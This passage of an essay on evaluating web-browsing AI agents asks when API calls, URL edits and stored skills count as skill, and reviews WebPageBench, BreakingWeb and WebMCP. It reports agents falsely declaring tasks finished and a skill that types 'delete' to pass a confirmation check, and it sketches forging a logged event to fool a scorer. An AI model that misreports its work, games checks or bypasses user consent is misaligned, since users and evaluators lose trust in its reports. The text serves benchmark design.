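| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 33.7% |

The two setups used different software, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an agent that reads page text doesn't have to find a button on the screen, and evaluators don't normally call this a bypass. A blind visitor uses a site in a similar way through a screen reader. Evaluators who object to shortcuts therefore need to say which ability they want to measure.

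Shortcuts vary in how much of the interface they skip. A script can still use every control, while a direct request may skip the page entirely. An agent that wrote its own function probably used the controls while exploring, so its score partly reflects that earlier work.

A shortcut that skips a sort menu usually avoids no check or request for consent, but one that skips a checkout page may bypass the total price and cancellation terms shown before the user confirms. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that some services rely on human interaction to advertise, collect preferences or obtain consent. Skipping an advertisement costs the site revenue, while skipping the cancellation terms could cost the user money. The user has the right to waive a confirmation that protects only the user, but not a check that protects the site or its other customers.

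### Reporting API use as a separate ability

Defenders of shortcuts can reply that calling functions is an ability distinct from browsing, and that evaluators can report it separately. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a user planning to visit museums in Anchorage wants to rank hotels by their total distance from all the museums. An agent with a callable function for Google Maps wrote a loop that looked up the distance from each hotel to each museum and added the results. A browser agent entered the museums as stops on a single route and used the length of that route, which is a different quantity. The agent with the function succeeded because it planned the calculation correctly, which a test of clicking would not measure.

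Song and colleagues already did this in 2024, and their table makes clear that the API score doesn't measure browsing ability. This largely answers the objection about misleading scores.

Reporting API scores separately does not answer the objection about checks and consent, because those scores can still include requests the agent should have asked the user to approve. It also requires evaluators to know which route the agent took. A hybrid agent often uses both routes in one task, so labelling each task would often not show which route produced the success. Stored functions make the route harder to identify, since a call named `search_listings` could operate a form, change a URL or send a request.

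### Four questions for judging a shortcut

There is no agreed standard for deciding when a shortcut counts as skill. The following questions are a synthesis of the premises above:

1. Did the task, or the stated purpose of the test, fix the route?
2. Does the shortcut pass the same checks as the visible route?
3. Does the site offer this route to users or to programs?
4. Can the user and the evaluator see what the shortcut did?

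The four answers should not be added up, because they address different issues. If the test required a specific route, success by another route is not evidence of the ability being tested, even if the shortcut was safe. A shortcut that avoids a check may be unsafe even if the test allowed any route. Visibility affects how much anyone can trust the other three answers. The answers to the first and third questions together identify a private channel.

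The table applies the questions to five kinds of shortcut. The second column is for a test that requires the agent to use the visible interface.

| Shortcut | Does it keep to the required route? | Does it pass the same checks? | Does the site offer it? | Is it visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed click sequence | Yes | Yes, but without pausing | Yes, to users | Yes, on the page |
| Sort parameter in a URL | Only if the rules allow edited addresses | Normally | Usually, through the sort menu | Yes, on the page and in the address |
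| Documented API call | No | The server's checks only | Yes, to programs | Only in a log of requests |
| Scraped admin table | Yes, if it reads displayed rows | The login, but perhaps not limits on copying | For viewing, perhaps not for copying | The answer is visible, the records read may not be |
| Undocumented request that changes data | No | Unknown | No | Only in a log of requests |

A replayed click sequence is the clearest case of learned skill. SkillWeaver's pill function uses the same fields and buttons as a visitor would, and anyone watching the browser can follow it. The main doubt is about confirmation dialogs. SkillWeaver's function for deleting branches types "delete" at once, which satisfies GitLab's check without serving its purpose. The function could instead end at the dialog, and the agent could ask the user before continuing.

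A function that sorts results by setting a URL parameter can reasonably count as skill on a shopping task if the site's sort menu opens the same address. The function shouldn't count as skill on a test of dropdown menus, because it never uses one. The case is less clear if the function requests an order that the menu doesn't list, since the site may have left that option out by accident or because sorting a large catalogue that way slows the server.

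A site that documents an API invites programs to use it, normally with a login and a limit on requests. Counting GitLab commits through a documented API is a real skill, and evaluators should record it as API use. Song and colleagues' test also included undocumented APIs and ones they had written themselves. On a live site, only the documented APIs would come with clear permission, so a test that combines all three shows what agents could do if websites were more accommodating than they are now.

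A **scraped admin table** is harder to judge because scraping changes nothing on the site. Suppose a shop manager asks which customer returned the most items, and the agent runs a stored function that reads every row of the orders table. If the manager can open the pages that contain those rows, the function only does faster what the manager could do by hand. But it might collect more than the request requires, such as names and addresses, or fields that are in the page's code but not displayed. A site may also let all staff view individual records but allow only a few to export them in bulk. Scraping the table would then bypass that restriction, even if the manager was allowed to view every page. The function is easier to defend if it reads only the columns it needs and lists them in its log.

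An **undocumented request that changes data** fails most of the criteria. The agent has inferred what the request does from the page's code or past traffic, and it can't know which of the page's checks the server repeats. The site also hasn't offered this route. On a test of interface use, the request counts as a private channel because it bypasses the interface. It might earn credit on a test that allows any route, but an agent should still ask the user before sending such a request on a live site. If the agent stores the request as a function, it should ask again each time it reuses the function, since approval of one booking doesn't cover later ones.

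### What evaluators can change

Evaluators can account for the route an agent takes by publishing separate results for agents restricted to the browser and agents with other tools, which requires a precise list of permitted actions. WebArena's list permits URL promotion. Yin and colleagues' agents could click, type, scroll and perform similar page operations, but their lists do not include opening an address or running code. Under lists like these, a stored skill could still count as browser use if it contained only permitted operations, so a replayed click sequence would qualify but WALT's sort function would not. WALT's objective rewards shorter scripts regardless of how they are shortened, so its developers would have to add this restriction.

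Route logs would help with visibility, but they need to record what each stored function did when it ran, as well as which actions the agent chose. A log of network traffic may not show whether the agent used the page. When a visitor presses "Add to cart", the page's code sends a request to the server, and an agent can send an identical request without pressing the button. An evaluator can tell the two apart by recording clicks as well as requests.

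Changing the interface reveals which skills depend on particular controls. If a site replaces its sort menu with a row of buttons, a script written for the menu will probably fail, but an agent that can find and use the buttons will succeed. A function that sets the sort order through the URL will also succeed if the address format is unchanged, because it bypasses the controls. Interface changes can therefore expose rigid scripts, but they can't show whether a skill that still works uses the page flexibly or bypasses it.

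Testing agents on unseen sites is a useful measure of how well they cope on first contact, but it leaves out the main purpose of a skill library, which is to benefit from earlier exploration. Evaluators could report one score on first contact and another after giving every agent the same exploration budget.

### WebPageBench

Two tests from September 2026 apply some of these ideas. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six imitation websites for *WebPageBench* that record what happens on them. For example, when a user or an agent adds a product to the basket, the page logs a `basket_add` event with the product's identifier and the quantity. These events are typed, meaning that each kind has a fixed name and set of values. Each task lists the events it requires, and a program, rather than a language model, judges the result by comparing this list with the log.

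One task asks for hotels in Zurich from 15 to 20 September for two guests. The log must contain five events: the choice of city, the start date, the end date, the number of guests, and the move to the search results. The task scores zero if any event is missing or has a value that doesn't match what the task specifies. The order of events usually doesn't matter. For quantities, the program checks the last event, so an agent that adds two items and then a third fails a task that asked for two.

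The test has 152 tasks: 65 originals and 87 variants with a changed interface. In a variant, the instructions and required events stay the same, but the page uses a different control. For example, the hotel site can let users enter dates through a pop-up calendar, a calendar that is always open, a single field for the whole range, or a box for typed dates. All of these send the same events. Only one setting changes in 82 of the variants, and in 12 of those it is the colour theme.

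This allows a direct measurement of how much an agent depends on one kind of control. If S is the success rate, D the original tasks and V their variants, the sensitivity gap is

Δ = S(D) − S(V).

An agent that completes 80% of tasks with the pop-up calendar and 50% with typed dates has a gap of 30 percentage points. A gap of zero is ambiguous because the agent could handle every calendar or none. Emelyanov and colleagues have not yet published separate results for the variants, so there are no measured gaps to compare.

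The published results include overall scores for 24 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to the browser. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash with a program called OpenManus, completed 82.2% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna with the same program declared every task finished, but only 59% were confirmed in the log, so an agent's own report is a poor substitute for a log. In another comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 79.6% of tasks when it started each one with a fresh memory and 69.7% when its memory carried over between tasks. This suggests that stored experience can also hurt performance, though these are single runs and the shared memory was not a library of tested functions.

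Many shortcuts would probably fail on WebPageBench. If an agent opened the hotel results through a hand-written URL, the page might report the move to the results but not the choice of city, dates and guests, and the task would fail. An ordinary direct request would have the same problem because the page's controls produce the events. Such a request could also change less, since the sites keep the basket and login in the browser's storage.

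However, the page sends these events to a server. An agent that read the page's code might find the server's address and send it a false `basket_add` event with the right product identifier. If the server accepted the event, the agent would pass without putting anything in the basket. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could in principle produce the required events without understanding the task, and that they have not done an adversarial audit. The sites also log clicks, key presses and scrolling, though the scoring program does not use these logs. An evaluator could check them for a basket event with no click before it.

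A replayed click sequence would pass WebPageBench because it produces the same events as an agent that chooses each step. The benchmark tests whether something operated the controls, but not whether the model decided how to operate them. That seems right for a test of executable skills, provided the results also identify which agents had a skill library.

### BreakingWeb

Yin and colleagues' test keeps the task fixed and makes the website behave unexpectedly. It has 519 tasks on seven imitation sites, including a shop, an email service and a patient portal. Each agent attempts every task twice, once on the normal site and once after an intervention. The interventions act in four places:

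- **Initial content:** the site contains misleading items, such as near-copies of the right product.
- **Stored data:** the site has scrambled dates or a missing record that the agent must find first.
- **Network:** a request is slow, returns an error, or receives a false report of success.
- **Page:** a button disappears, a label is in the wrong place, or an overlay blocks the controls.

In one task, the agent has to put the cheapest electronics item in the basket. The intervention adds three similar cables at the same price of $7.99. The server also ignores the first two attempts to add anything to the basket but reports that they worked. A careful agent can recover by reading the product details and then checking the basket.

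Success rates for six agents that read page text fell by an average of 22.9 points. Human participants' success rate fell less on a sample of 140 tasks, from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the task. In 75% of the agents' classified failures, the agent declared itself finished although a required change was missing. False reports of success were especially disruptive, and the agents failed 70% of runs that included one.

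These results matter for skill libraries even though the agents in the test had none. A function that adds a product to the basket may rely only on the server's reply to confirm the addition and still pass its tests on a normal site. If the server later gives a false reply, every call to the function will repeat the error until something checks the basket.

BreakingWeb would not detect a direct request. The scoring program compares the site's data before and after the run, so any request that makes the right change and leaves protected data alone would pass. The sites keep audit logs, but Yin and colleagues do not use them for scoring. The restricted list of actions prevents direct requests in the published results. If another team gave its agent a terminal or a library of request functions, the scoring program would still accept the results.

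The interventions also wouldn't reliably expose such an agent. Only the changes to the page itself, about 5% of the total, would affect clicking but not direct requests. The near-identical cables would also appear in data fetched from the server, and a direct request to fill the basket would receive the same false success message. An agent could therefore do well on BreakingWeb by checking its work, even if it can't operate a page. Checking is a valuable ability, but evaluators would need a route log to know how much of the score also reflects interface use.

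### Operations that sites declare themselves

Site owners could remove some of the doubt by stating which operations agents may call. WebMCP is a proposed way to do this in the browser. A developer gives an operation a name, a description and a list of inputs, and a visiting agent can call it as a tool. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a page for booking consultations. When a user asks for Tuesday at two o'clock, an agent without the tool has to interpret the page's calendar and form, while an agent with it calls `bookSlot` with a date, a time, a name and an email address. The page's code then makes the booking.

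The second agent skips the calendar, but it does so with a tool that the site offers. According to Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), a tool has the same access as the page's other code and can't get around the site's login or authorisation checks. The developer decides whether the tool asks the user for confirmation. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, includes a way for a tool to pause and ask the user, and a label for tools that only read data, but a developer could leave out the pause or apply the label wrongly.

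How much users can see of what a tool does also depends partly on how developers write it. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* presents tools as running visibly on the page, so that users can trust the result. Microsoft says more cautiously that tools *can* update the page. A tool that sends a booking to the server and returns a short message might leave the user little to inspect.

WebMCP is still experimental. According to its December 2026 documentation, Microsoft offers it for testing in the Edge browser, and the proposal is not on the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standards track. W3C's *14 webmachinelearning minutes* (2026) show that in May the group working on it agreed to seek early outside review and did not yet have a formal threat model. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) identifies structural security flaws in the draft, so a page's declaration of a tool is not enough to make the tool trustworthy.

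Jiang and colleagues propose a broader idea called web verbs. A verb is a function for one operation on a site, with defined inputs and outputs and a description of what it does. It can also state conditions that must hold before and after it runs, carry labels for the site's policies, and keep a log. For a risky operation, the verb could prepare each step and leave the final confirmation to the user. Jiang and colleagues say they don't intend verbs to bypass the existing web.

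However, a site may not have approved every verb that agents use on it. Jiang and colleagues want outside developers to write verbs too, so that agents don't have to wait for every site to take part. Those verbs would have much the same standing as functions in a shared skill library. The proposed naming system could let each site control the names under its own domain, as in `amazon.com::addToCart`, so that an agent would know whether it was calling the site's own version or someone else's.

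Jiang and colleagues recommend hiding from the agent whether a verb operates the page or sends a request to the server. This makes planning easier but evaluation harder, because a log that lists only inputs and outputs would not show which route the verb took. A verb intended for use in tests should also record its route.

Even when a site fully approves a verb or tool, it is still unclear what an agent's score means. In the booking demonstration, an agent that uses the calendar and one that chooses a tool and fills in four values can end with the same appointment, but they have shown different abilities. Jiang and colleagues note that existing tests were not designed for agents that work with such functions. They call for new tests that check whether a workflow follows the user's intent and the site's policies, as well as whether it reaches the answer.

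Whether a shortcut is permitted is a separate question from what the run measures, as the hotel task shows. If TravelHub had declared a tool for opening the checkout, GPT-5.5 could have called it with the site's permission and without reading the page's code. The run would still not have tested whether GPT-5.5 could close a moving popup.
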